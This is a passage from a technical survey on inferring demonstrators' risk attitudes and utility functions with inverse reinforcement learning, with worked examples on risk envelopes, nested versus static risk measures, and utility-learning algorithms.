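A different cost can reveal the lower end of the envelope. Suppose the cost of w = 0 increases by 1. The demonstrator now fears w = 0, so it considers the lowest probability of w = 1 and plays that value. If we observe u = 0.2, the same calculation gives τ′ = 0.96 and the half-space v ≥ 0.2. Together, the two observations determine the envelope, which runs from 0.2 to 0.4.

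Some actions don't help the learner narrow down the envelope. With the original cost, a demonstrator whose envelope includes 0.5 plays u = 0.5. Both outcomes then cost 0.25, so the inequality holds for every v and the learner excludes nothing. We could conclude that 0.5 belongs to the envelope, but the method only records what lies outside it. Actions at the limit of the possible range can also be uninformative. If the demonstrator could not go above 0.4, playing 0.4 would only show that they didn't want to go lower. The linear program then has its maximum at v = 1, and the half-space again excludes nothing.

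### How the cuts accumulate

The learner starts with all possible distributions and removes some after each informative action. To predict an action, it treats the remaining set as the demonstrator's envelope and minimises the worst-case expected cost. Because the set initially contains every distribution, the learner first assumes a demonstrator who considers only the worst case. In the example, it predicts 0.5 at first and 0.4 after the observation.

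Individual cuts can be loose. Suppose that w can also be 0.5. Then u = 0.4 is optimal under any distribution that gives w an average of 0.4, and the expected cost under these distributions ranges from 0.04 to 0.24. The learner has to allow for the highest value, so its half-space still permits a probability of up to 0.66 for w = 1, as long as the rest is on w = 0.5.

Earlier cuts help tighten later ones, because the linear program can leave out distributions the learner has already excluded. If the learner already knows from earlier choices that w = 0 has a probability of at most 0.5, τ′ falls from 0.24 to 0.19 and the limit on the probability of w = 1 falls from 0.66 to 0.51.

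However, the learner can never undo a cut. If the demonstrator in the two-outcome example plays 0.3 once by mistake and 0.4 from then on, the learner rules out everything above 0.3 and keeps predicting 0.3. The tighter version of the method fails at the next 0.4, since no remaining distribution could explain it. A Boltzmann learner would treat the 0.3 as noise. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same problem with demonstrators whose risk attitude changes midway.

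### What convergence guarantees

Singh and colleagues prove that the predictions become exact in the limit, under these conditions:

- The learner sees infinitely many optimal actions, in states that come arbitrarily close to every state in a region S. This region is convex, closed and bounded.
- In each outcome, the cost is strictly convex in the action, so it has no flat stretches, and continuous in the state.
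- In each outcome, the actions that cost less than any given amount form a bounded set.

Then, for every state in S, the envelope that remains after all the cuts predicts exactly the action that the demonstrator would take.

The proof uses the tighter version of the cuts. Right after the learner processes an action, its envelope reproduces that action exactly. The envelopes also shrink towards a limit. Strict convexity ensures that each state has a single best action, which changes only slightly when the state or the envelope changes slightly. Exact predictions at nearby states therefore extend to every state in S. Without convexity, the remaining set still contains the true envelope, but whether the predictions converge is an open question.

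The theorem covers actions in S, not the envelope. Suppose the cost is (u − x − w)², where the state x shifts the target. A demonstrator with an envelope from 0.2 to 0.4 plays x + 0.4 in every state. All the theorem's conditions hold and the learner predicts every action perfectly, but it settles on an envelope from 0 to 0.4 because no choice depends on the lower end. If we then add 1 to the cost when w = 0, the learner predicts x, but the demonstrator plays x + 0.2. Skalse and Abate's results show a similar problem with rewards.

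### How to fill in the unseen part

The learner has to assume whatever the demonstrator's choices don't determine. Majumdar and colleagues use the largest risk envelope consistent with those choices, which is the most cautious option.

*Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Li, 2016) starts from a reference risk function, such as expected cost, and looks for the smallest change that makes the observed choices optimal. If the reference is expected cost with a probability of 0.4 for w = 1, the action u = 0.4 is already optimal, so Li's method would keep the single probability of 0.4. The half-space method would allow any probability from 0 to 0.4. Either method could be wrong about how the demonstrator reacts to the extra charge.

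Li also doesn't require positive homogeneity. Föllmer and Weber give the corresponding formula, which in terms of costs is

ρ(Z) = max over q of { E_q[Z] − α(q) }

The penalty α(q) is larger for distributions that the demonstrator takes less seriously. A coherent measure allows only a penalty of zero inside the envelope and infinity outside it, while a convex measure also allows values in between, which can represent partial doubt about a distribution. Li's learner can also use direct comparisons between pairs of risky losses. If the true risk function is convex, the estimate can converge to it as these comparisons accumulate. This is a stronger result than matching the demonstrator's actions, but it requires collecting the comparisons in addition to the demonstrations.

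### A test with a known cost

Both Majumdar and colleagues and Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear-quadratic systems. The state x has ten dimensions, the demonstrator chooses five control inputs u, and one of three disturbances w occurs. The next state and the cost are

x₁ = A(w) · x₀ + B(w) · u

C = uᵀRu + x₁ᵀQx₁

The cost function penalises large inputs and next states that are far from zero. The matrices A, B and Q are random, and R is the identity matrix. The true envelope is the smallest convex set containing some random distributions.

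After about 20 demonstrations, the learner's envelope was close to the true one. Singh and colleagues also measured the error in the predicted actions on 30 separate demonstrations, and it had already dropped sharply after about 10 training demonstrations. The predicted actions converged first, which makes sense because the learner can predict them well without knowing the whole envelope.

This setting is favourable for the method. The three probabilities sum to 1, so only two are unknown, and the five inputs provide five optimality conditions. Unless some inputs are at their limits, a single action will usually determine v completely, and the cut will touch the true envelope. The example with one input and three possible disturbances had only one condition for two unknowns, so its cut was very loose. The setting is also favourable because the simulated demonstrators never made mistakes.

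Progress can still stall when new actions repeat old cuts. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran similar tests on six random pairs of system and demonstrator, with 30 runs of 100 steps for each pair. The original method often converged quickly, but redundant demonstrations slowed some runs. They therefore let the learner influence the disturbances. Before each step, the learner estimates the direction of the next cut for each possible disturbance, and favours disturbances whose cuts would differ most from the useful ones so far. This made convergence faster and more consistent between runs. The method requires a learner that can affect the demonstrator's surroundings, as a robot car can when the demonstrator is driving behind it.

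### When the cost is also unknown

To infer the cost as well, Singh and colleagues assume that it is a weighted sum of known features. The unknown weights c are nonnegative and sum to 1. Fixing the sum doesn't affect a coherent demonstrator's choices, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves them unchanged. It would affect the choices of an entropic demonstrator, whose caution depends on the scale of the costs.

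The expected cost now contains products of two unknowns, the probability v(j) of outcome j and the weight c(h) of feature h. These products would make the program non-linear, so Singh and colleagues treat each one as a new variable z_jh. The expected cost is linear in the matrix of these variables, z = vcᵀ, so the learner can again solve a linear program for each action and collect half-spaces, now in the space of these matrices. The program requires the entries of z to lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

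The learner can predict actions directly from the remaining region of matrices. But separate estimates of the weights and probabilities are easier to interpret, and they are necessary for predicting someone who has the same risk attitude but a different cost. They come from the sums of the rows and columns. For example, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, z looks like this:

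| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Row sum (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| w = 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Column sum (weight) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The rows of a true product are multiples of each other, so the matrix has rank one. This condition isn't convex, so the linear program leaves it out. The program therefore allows a matrix with 0.60 and 0 in the top row and 0.15 and 0.25 in the bottom row. Its sums are the same, but it describes someone who cares only about feature 1 if w = 0 and mostly about feature 2 if w = 1, which no single set of weights can produce. As a result, the recovered weights and probabilities are only approximate.

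Adding a second feature to the earlier example, the effort u² of choosing a large number, shows the effect. If (u − w)² has weight c and effort has weight 1 − c, the demonstrator's best action is c × v, where v is the highest probability that the envelope gives w = 1 (as long as c × v is below 0.5). A demonstrator who plays 0.4 could therefore have c = 1 and v = 0.4, or c = 0.5 and v = 0.8. The learner finds only that the entry of z for w = 1 and (u − w)² is at most 0.4.

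Singh and colleagues apply the row and column sums to each corner of the remaining region. In this example it has six corners:

| Non-zero entries of z | Probability of w = 1 | Weight of (u − w)² | Rank one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on (w = 0, distance) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 on (w = 0, effort) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 on (w = 1, effort) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0.4 on (w = 1, distance), 0.6 on (w = 0, distance) | 0.4 | 1 | yes |
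| 0.4 on (w = 1, distance), 0.6 on (w = 1, effort) | 1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 0.4 on (w = 1, distance), 0.6 on (w = 0, effort) | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |

Here "distance" means the feature (u − w)². The learner still predicts u = 0.4 correctly, although the estimated weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

Singh and colleagues suggest judging the quality of the recovery by whether the weight estimates from the corners cluster tightly and whether each corner is close to rank one. In this example, five of the six corners have exactly rank one, so only the scatter in the weight estimates shows that the recovery failed.

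Recovery worked much better in Singh and colleagues' linear-quadratic test with an unknown cost. They kept the same kind of system but built the cost from three random quadratic features with random weights. After 200 demonstrations, the recovered envelope was close to the true one and the weight estimates clustered near the true weights. With three outcomes and three features, z has nine entries that add up to 1, which leaves eight unknowns for the five optimality conditions. A single action therefore no longer determines z, so learning is probably slower than with a known cost. They don't report how few demonstrations would have been enough. They also gave the learner the correct three features, so the test didn't cover demonstrators who care about something the features leave out.

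## What changes when the demonstrator plans several steps ahead?

The half-space method works for single decisions. When costs arrive over time, inference also requires knowing whether the demonstrator applies the risk measure once to the total or again at every stage. The distinction doesn't matter for a risk-neutral learner, because the expected total is the same either way.

### Assessing the total or each stage

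Suppose a demonstrator faces two independent costs, each 0 or 10 with equal chance. The total is 0 with probability ¼, 10 with probability ½ and 20 with probability ¼. In a static assessment, the demonstrator applies CVaR at level 0.5 to the total, which averages the worst half of cases. Half of those cost 20 and half cost 10, so the CVaR is 15.

A nested assessment works backwards. The worst half of the cases for the second cost all cost 10, so its CVaR is 10, whatever the first cost was. The demonstrator adds this 10 to the first cost, which gives 10 or 20, and the worst half of those cases cost 20. The nested assessment is therefore 20, the same as the worst possible total. For more stages, the formula is

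ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + ρ(Z₃ + ⋯)))

where each inner ρ uses what the demonstrator will know by then.

The gap comes from the risk envelope, which for CVaR at level 0.5 allows the chance of any outcome to at most double. The static assessment doubles the chance of two bad costs once, from ¼ to ½. The nested assessment can double the chance of a bad cost at each stage, which raises the chance of two from ¼ to 1. With ten such costs, the expected total is 50, the static assessment is 62 and the nested one is 100. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) also describes nested measures as more conservative.

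A learner that assumes static assessment when the demonstrator's is nested, or the reverse, will misjudge the demonstrator's risk attitude. If a demonstrator using static CVaR at level 0.5 values the two costs at 15, a learner that assumes nested CVaR will infer a milder level of 0.67. If a demonstrator using nested CVaR at level 0.5 values them at 20, a learner that assumes static CVaR will infer a level of 0.25 or lower.

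### Time consistency

Suppose the demonstrator can pay 8 to avoid the second cost after seeing the first. At that point the second cost has a CVaR of 10, so they will want to pay regardless of the first cost. But at the outset, a plan to pay leads to a total of 8 or 18, with a static CVaR of 18, while a plan not to pay has a static CVaR of 15. The static demonstrator therefore plans not to pay, then always changes their mind after seeing the first cost. For the nested demonstrator, the nested CVaR at the outset is 18 with payment and 20 without, so they plan to pay and still want to later.

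*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) formally defines time consistency. A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever two plans have the same cost now and the first will look no riskier than the second in any situation that can arise at the next stage, the first also looks no riskier today. Given a few further conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form.

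Nesting also makes planning easier. The demonstrator can summarise everything that may happen after a state s in one number V(s), and find it with a Bellman recursion:

V(s) = min over a of { C(s, a) + γ · ρ(V(s′)) }

This is the usual recursion for expected cost, with ρ replacing the expectation. Shen and colleagues' Q-learning rule has the same nested structure. Under a static measure, the best action may also depend on costs already incurred, so the planner has to track those costs as well as the state.

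Nesting has a drawback, however. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that the value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive as well as on the distribution of their total. In the example, settling both costs with a single draw would lower the nested assessment from 20 to 15 without changing the distribution of the total. A nested demonstrator therefore cares about when the uncertainty resolves, which is one reason a nested CVaR level is hard to interpret.

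The entropic measure, (1/β) · log E[exp(βZ)] for a cost Z, avoids this conflict when there is no discounting. With β = 0.1, it assigns 6.2 to each of the two costs and 12.4 to the pair, under both the static and the nested assessment. With discounting, the two assessments differ, because a static entropic demonstrator becomes less risk-averse towards later costs while a nested one applies the same β at every stage. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that a static entropic demonstrator in an ordinary MDP can still choose optimally using only the current state and the time.

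### Preparing and reacting

Singh and colleagues use nested coherent measures for their multi-step method. They developed it for a driving game in which a participant follows another car. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly continues as before, accelerates, brakes or changes lanes.

Singh and colleagues divide the time around each draw into two phases. In the "prepare" phase, the driver doesn't know the next manoeuvre, so one sequence of actions has to serve for all four possibilities. In the "react" phase, the driver has seen the manoeuvre and can respond. The prepare phase starts 0.7 seconds before each draw and the react phase ends 0.8 seconds after it, which roughly matches how participants behaved in training.

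The modelled driver looks ahead over two draws and minimises

C(prepare) + ρ( C(react) + C(prepare again) + ρ( C(react again) ) )

The same risk envelope applies at both draws. The driver follows the plan until the end of the first react phase, then plans again over the next two draws.

In the model, the driver knows when each draw will happen. In an earlier version of the game, Majumdar and colleagues showed participants a bar that counted down to each draw. They expected that without this cue, cautious drivers might keep a large constant distance instead of dropping back before each draw.

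### Plans for events that did not happen

If the leading car brakes, we see how the driver reacts to braking but not how they would have reacted to a lane change. The learner needs both reactions, because the driver's best preparation depends on how well they could recover in each case.

Majumdar and colleagues solve this problem for a driver who plans ahead over only one draw. Once the draw has happened, no uncertainty remains, so the driver's risk attitude no longer matters. The learner can therefore use standard IRL to estimate the cost function from the observed reactions. It then computes the best reaction to each manoeuvre that didn't occur and solves a linear program like the one for single decisions.

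Suppose the demonstrator in the earlier example chooses u before learning whether w is 0 or 1, and can then correct it by an amount d. The cost is (u + d − w)² + d², so the best correction is half the remaining distance, d = (w − u)/2. If we observe u = 0.4, then w = 0 and a correction of −0.2, the learner can calculate that the correction for w = 1 would have been 0.3. The costs in the two cases are 0.08 and 0.18, and u = 0.4 is optimal if w = 1 has a probability of 0.4. The expected cost is then 0.12, so the learner rules out every probability v of w = 1 for which 0.08 + 0.10v > 0.12. This leaves v ≤ 0.4, as in the version without corrections.

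When a second random draw is still to come, the demonstrator's reaction to the first must also prepare for the second. The reactions that the learner did not observe therefore depend on the risk envelope, which the learner is trying to find. The optimality conditions multiply unknown plans by unknown probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex, and Singh and colleagues conclude that it is intractable.

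### An envelope with adjustable limits

They therefore stop deriving the faces of the envelope from individual actions. Instead, they fix the directions of the faces in advance and let the learner adjust how far each one moves inwards:

P_r = { v : a_jᵀv ≤ b_j − r_j for every face j }

Here v is a list of probabilities, a_j is the fixed direction of face j, and b_j is the largest value that a_jᵀv can take over all probability distributions. If all the offsets r_j are zero, the envelope contains every distribution, and larger offsets shrink it.

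For the driving game, Singh and colleagues use eight faces, two for each manoeuvre, so the offsets set upper and lower limits on the four probabilities. In the example with two outcomes, an envelope from 0.2 to 0.4 for w = 1 has an offset of 0.6 on the upper limit and 0.2 on the lower. The learner must also keep the envelope from becoming empty. If all four manoeuvres had an upper limit of 0.2, for example, the probabilities could not sum to 1.

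Eight limits can represent the envelope for CVaR at level 0.5. The probabilities in the game are 0.3 for each of the first three manoeuvres and 0.1 for the lane change, so the envelope's upper limits are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. But eight limits cannot express a belief that braking is at least as likely as accelerating, because that requires a slanted face. With enough directions, the method can represent any envelope with flat faces. Singh and colleagues suggest taking the directions from the cuts that the method for one draw produces.

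### Planning backwards with noise

The learner now has to compute how likely the observed actions are for given offsets r and cost weights c. A probability for every possible plan of preparation and reaction would be too hard to normalise, so Singh and colleagues simplify again by assuming that the driver picks a complete 1.5-second trajectory from a finite set at the start of each prepare phase. The modelled driver must now wait until the next choice of trajectory to respond to a manoeuvre.

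The learner evaluates the trajectories backwards. At the last stage, the assessed cost of trajectory u is

τ(u) = ρ_r(C(u))

where ρ_r is the worst-case expected cost over P_r. At earlier stages it is

τ(u) = ρ_r( C(u) + softmin τ(u′) )

The soft minimum runs over the trajectories u′ available at the next stage, separately for each manoeuvre that may occur in between. It equals −log Σ exp(−τ(u′)). For two trajectories with assessed costs of 1 and 2, it is 0.69, below the true minimum of 1. Unlike the true minimum, it changes smoothly with the costs, which makes it easier to optimise. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues used a more stable alternative that averages the costs with Boltzmann weights. In the same example, it gives 1.27 for β = 1.

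Finally, the learner assumes that the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy based on the assessed costs τ(u). It matches each observed 1.5-second segment to the closest available trajectory, and adjusts r and c together to maximise the average log probability of the matched trajectories.

To improve the offsets, the learner calculates how the assessed costs change with each limit. In the single-decision example, u = 0.4 costs 0.16 if w = 0 and 0.36 if w = 1, so lowering the upper limit on w = 1 by 0.01 reduces the assessed cost by 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. The lower limit doesn't affect the assessed cost of this action, but it does affect that of rejected actions such as u = 0.8, for which w = 0 is the worse outcome. If the Boltzmann model describes the demonstrator's mistakes correctly, how rarely they pick such actions therefore provides some evidence about the lower limit.

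The half-space method gets no such evidence from u = 0.4. The new method is also more robust to mistakes, because one unusual action only makes some envelopes less likely.

### What the method gives up

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks both guarantees of the half-space method. The fitted envelope may exclude distributions that belong to the true one, so the learner can underestimate the demonstrator's caution. They also have no proof that the learner's predictions become exact with more data. The likelihood can have several local maxima, and its slope is undefined at some points, which they avoid with small manual corrections, such as adding 0.01 to the offset of a face that no longer touches the envelope. The case for the method therefore depends on how well it predicts real drivers.

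The short horizon keeps the computation manageable. For the driving game, Singh and colleagues grouped each participant's control inputs into 15 typical trajectories for the first stage and 5 for the second. With four manoeuvres, the learner must solve 15 linear programs for the first stage and 15 × 4 × 5 = 300 for the second, for every observed segment and every setting of the parameters. A third stage with 5 trajectories would add 6,000 linear programs.

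The setting is also narrower than a general MDP. The same four manoeuvres can occur whatever the driver does, so a single envelope covers every decision. In an MDP, each action can have its own possible next states and probabilities. A learner would then need a separate envelope for every state and action, or a rule that derives them all from the known transition probabilities. The model doesn't cover a leading car that responds to the driver, which Singh and colleagues leave for future work.

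### Inverse methods for general MDPs

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) uses such a rule. The demonstrator applies a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels to the next state's value, as in the Bellman recursion above. The learner has to find the cost function, the weights on the CVaR levels and the discount factor. It can choose the transition probabilities in each round, and it sees the demonstrator's complete policy. Cheng and colleagues prove that the learner can eventually identify the right combination by using randomly chosen environments, provided that combination is on a finite list of candidates. Their method covers many more environments than the driving model, but it requires much more control over the demonstrator's surroundings.

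Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with ordinary recorded demonstrations. They treat the reward as random and infer its whole distribution, but they fix the risk measure in advance, usually as CVaR at level 0.05. In Lazzati and Metelli's terms, this is the problem of learning the reward when the risk attitude is known.

In one test, a simulated risk-averse demonstrator could go to a goal with a reliable reward or one with a variable reward, and chose the reliable goal in 9 out of 10 episodes. The learner correctly inferred that both goals were valuable and that the second goal's reward varied. A comparison method that matched only average rewards missed the variance. The learner has to assume that the demonstrator is risk-averse, because if it assumed a risk-neutral demonstrator, it would have to explain the avoidance by a lower average reward.

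Wu and colleagues also tested simulated robots with ten demonstrations each. In the running task, each step above a certain speed carries a 0.1 probability of a penalty of 70. Their learner scored 3,469 on this task, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for a method that only copied the demonstrator's actions.

This penalty shows why the choice between static and nested risk matters. Wu and colleagues' convergence proof uses a nested measure, but their algorithm applies CVaR to the distribution of the return. Over 100 fast steps without discounting, the expected number of penalties is 10. Static CVaR at level 0.05 gives about 17 penalties, while nested CVaR gives 100, because each step has a 10% chance of a penalty and so the worst 5% of outcomes at that step all include one. The proof therefore applies to a far more cautious runner than the one the algorithm models. Wu and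 colleagues report that the results are not very sensitive to the assumed measure if it is reasonably close to the demonstrator's, and they leave learning the measure to future work.

Entropic risk offers another way to handle different probabilities for each action. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the nested recursion for rewards:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (γ/β) · log E[exp(β · V(s′))] }

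A risk-averse demonstrator, with a negative β, acts as if an opponent could change the probabilities of the next state from p to q, but doing so would add (γ/|β|) · KL(q‖p) to the demonstrator's reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far q is from p. β alone determines how much the demonstrator distrusts the next-state probabilities for every action, so the learner doesn't need a separate envelope for each action.

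Ratliff and Mazumdar's entropic learner infers this number in a general MDP when the reward is known, since their λ equals β/γ. Work from 2026 has mainly advanced the forward problem of computing a policy from a known reward. For example, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how many simulated transitions this takes. These results matter for inference because a learner that must also find the reward may need to solve the forward problem for every candidate reward.

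## How is a utility function over total reward learned?

Under the prospect valuation rule and under coherent risk measures, adding a fixed sum to every outcome never changes the demonstrator's choice. Lazzati and Metelli drop this restriction by having the demonstrator assign a utility to the total reward of an episode, so the demonstrator's caution can depend on the reward already collected. The learner knows the rewards and infers only the utility function.

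The demonstrator chooses the policy that maximises

E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + ⋯ + r_H) ]

where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. U can be any continuous function that always rises with the total. Lazzati and Metelli set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. This loses nothing, because shifting or stretching a utility function doesn't change any choice. The model has no Boltzmann noise, so the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

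### Why past reward matters

The square-root demonstrator prefers a sure €50 to an even chance of €150 or nothing when they have collected nothing. If they have already collected €1,000 in the same episode, the sure payment has a utility of √1050 = 32.40 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½·√1150 + ½·√1000 = 32.77, so they gamble. Their preference switches once they have collected more than €6.25, the amount at which both options have an expected utility of 7.5.

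A policy that depends only on the current state has to treat these cases alike. Suppose an earlier draw pays €1,000 or nothing with equal chance, and the demonstrator then faces the choice. Always taking the sure payment has an expected utility of 19.74, always gambling has 19.45, and choosing according to past reward has 19.92. Choosing according to past reward is therefore worth as much as a certain €397, compared with €390 for always taking the sure payment. Lazzati and Metelli state that ignoring past reward loses 0.5 in a four-step example, but the utilities they give for it imply a loss of about 0.40.

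Like static CVaR, this model is applied once, to the total reward. But the demonstrator never wants to abandon their plan halfway, because a plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each intermediate outcome.

To compute the best policy, Lazzati and Metelli use an established method that includes the reward collected so far, y, in the state, so s becomes (s, y). Action a leads to (s′, y + r(s, a)) with the same probability that it leads from s to s′ in the original problem. The new reward is zero until the last step, where it is U(y + r(s, a)). The demonstrator therefore maximises expected return in an ordinary MDP, which a planner can solve by working backwards from the last step.

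The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, if every sequence of states and actions has a different total reward. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a multiple of a small number ε₀. With five steps and ε₀ = 0.01, there are at most 501 totals to track.

A task reveals nothing about U if nothing in it is random, because each plan then leads to a single total, and every increasing utility function ranks these totals in the same order.

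### Which utility functions fit?

The feasible set contains every utility function U that fits the observed behaviour, meaning that no other policy would have given the demonstrator a higher expected utility under U. Each alternative policy adds one inequality that is linear in the values of U, and these inequalities narrow the feasible set much as half-spaces narrow the risk envelope.

In an example from the paper, the demonstrator chooses between two actions with these chances:

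| | Return of 1 | Return of 1.5 | Return of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Rejected action | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The chosen action has the lower average return, 1.35 against 1.40, so a risk-neutral demonstrator would not have taken it. A utility function fits if

0.4·U(1) + 0.5·U(1.5) + 0.1·U(2) ≥ 0.2·U(1) + 0.8·U(1.5)

Since U(2) = 2, this simplifies to U(1.5) ≤ (2 + 2·U(1))/3. By rejecting the other action, the demonstrator accepts an extra 20% chance of getting 1 instead of 1.5 in exchange for an extra 10% chance of getting 2 instead of 1.5. The rise from 1.5 to 2 must therefore be worth at least twice as much to them as the rise from 1 to 1.5.

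Very different utility functions fit this choice. One assigns a utility of 0.1 to a return of 1 and 0.5 to a return of 1.5, while another assigns 1.8 and 1.85. A demonstrator with U(1) = 0.1 would give up a sure return of 1 for any chance of 2 above 5%, but one with U(1) = 1.8 would need a chance above 90%.

### When a utility function that fits still fails

Lazzati and Metelli construct examples in which picking the wrong function from the feasible set spoils predictions, imitation or evaluation.

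In the prediction example, the first action gives a return of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal chance, and the second gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chance. The demonstrator chooses the first, which fits any utility function with U(1) ≥ U(0.25) + U(0.75). The transition probabilities then change, and the second action now gives a return of 1 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. The table shows two utility functions that fit the original choice, with the expected utilities they give for the new one.

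| U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Wider gamble | 30% chance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.748 | 0.597 |

The original choice doesn't show how much the demonstrator values a return of 0.75. If they value it at almost nothing, they will switch to the 30% chance. If they value it about half as much as a return of 1, they will stay with the wider gamble.

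A change in the rewards can have the same effect. For example, two utility functions might both fit the old behaviour and differ only in the utility of a return of 1, which is 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second. The new choice is between an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5, which has an expected utility of 0.80 under both functions, and a 90% chance of 1, which has an expected utility of 0.81 under the first and 0.72 under the second. The 90% chance is therefore the better option under the first function, but the even chance is better under the second.

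Imitating a demonstrator through a learned utility function can fail even in the original environment. Suppose the demonstrator takes a sure total reward of 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One utility function that fits this choice gives both options the same expected utility, so a learner that adopts it may take the 9% chance. If the demonstrator's true utilities are 1.099 for 0.5 and 1.1 for 1, the 9% chance has an expected utility of 0.099, compared with 1.099 for the sure reward. Lazzati and Metelli point out that copying the demonstrator's actions directly avoids this problem.

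An example without any randomness is enough to show that demonstrations can leave a plan's utility undetermined. A demonstrator who picks a sure return of 2 over a sure return of 1 has shown only that they prefer more to less. A plan that returns 1 could have a utility of 0.1 or 1.1 for them, and the learner can't tell which.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a utility function that fits the demonstrations can fail badly in the worst case, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

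### What more environments add

Demonstrations from several environments shrink the feasible set, because the same utility function must fit all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that only one function remains if the learner sees all optimal behaviour for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards. This holds whenever there are at least three states, two actions and two steps.

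The proof relies on standard gambles, a common technique for measuring utilities. The learner varies the odds of a gamble until the demonstrator is indifferent between the gamble and a sure return. Three such probabilities determine U(1):

U(1.5) = q₁·H + (1 − q₁)·U(1)

U(1) = q₂·U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)·U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃·U(1)

For example, a demonstrator with two steps and the utility function √(2G) for a return of G is indifferent at q₁ = 0.543, q₂ = 0.566 and q₃ = 0.707. Solving the equations gives the correct value, U(1) = 1.41. Finding the utility of each other return then takes only one more gamble. A simpler, direct gamble between 0 and H isn't possible because both outcomes follow the same first action and share its reward. If that reward is 0, the total can't reach H.

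No real dataset covers every environment. The proof also requires exact points of indifference. A learner can only approximate these, and only if it can adjust the odds that the demonstrator faces. Cheng and colleagues' method for weighted CVaRs requires similar control.

### Testing a utility function

Lazzati and Metelli developed two algorithms for finite data. Both measure how badly a utility function fits by the expected utility that the demonstrator gave up:

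misfit(U) = highest achievable E[U(return)] − the demonstrator's E[U(return)]

For someone who takes the sure 50 over the coin flip, a linear utility function has a misfit of 75 − 50 = 25, while a square-root one has a misfit of zero. With several environments, the total misfit is the sum of the misfits in each.

CATY-UL tests a utility function that the user supplies. It needs demonstrations from each environment and a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from these draws, then uses the running-total method to compute the highest achievable expected utility. It estimates the demonstrator's expected utility from the returns in the demonstrations. If the total misfit is at most a chosen tolerance Δ, the algorithm classifies the utility function as fitting.

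With high probability, the answer is correct unless the true misfit is within ε of the tolerance. For a single utility function and N environments, the number of demonstrations needed per environment grows as N²H²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, because the demonstrations are needed only to estimate the distribution of returns. The method also needs about N²·S·A·H⁴/ε² simulator draws per environment, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

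Testing many utility functions on the same data takes more demonstrations than testing one. The number grows as N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴, where L is the steepest slope that the utility functions may have. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many demonstrations, compared with four times for a single function. The limit on the slope excludes the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero. Ratliff and Mazumdar had to smooth the prospect value function for the same reason.

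### Finding a utility function that fits

TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility function with a small misfit. It starts with any candidate and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the candidate in each environment and simulate its returns.
2. Lower the utility of returns that this policy produces more often than the demonstrator does, and raise the utility of returns that it produces less often.
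3. Replace the result with the nearest function that never decreases, is not too steep and has the right values at 0 and H.

The output is the average of all the candidates.

Suppose the demonstrator takes the sure 50 over the coin flip, and the search starts with a utility equal to the amount of money. The utilities of 0 and 150 stay fixed, so only the utility of 50 can change. The flip is worth 75, so the best policy under the first candidate is to gamble, and the update raises the utility of 50. With a step size of 10, it rises from 50 to 60, 70 and then 80, where the sure payment beats the flip and the updates stop. The average over all rounds approaches 80 as the rounds continue.

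Any value from 75 up to 150 would have fitted equally well, and the search stopped at 80 only because of its starting point and step size. On this scale, a demonstrator with a square-root utility function assigns 86.6 to the sure 50.

The misfit is a convex function of the utility values, so this search, unlike the one over prospect parameters, can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the total misfit of the output is at most ε after a number of rounds that grows as N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. In simulations with up to 1,000 states and 20 actions, the number of rounds needed rose with the number of environments but not with the number of states or actions. Larger environments still took longer because each round includes a planning step.

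### Fifteen people and a game with four levels

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a game with five rounds and four levels. Players start at the second level. In each round, they have three options:

- stay at the current level, which pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level
- collect twice that amount, with a 20% chance of falling one level (except at the lowest)
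- try to climb, which pays nothing and succeeds one time in three (except at the top)

The participants knew all the rules. They said what they would do in 33 combinations of level, round and money already collected, and Lazzati and Metelli used the nearest answers to fill in the rest.

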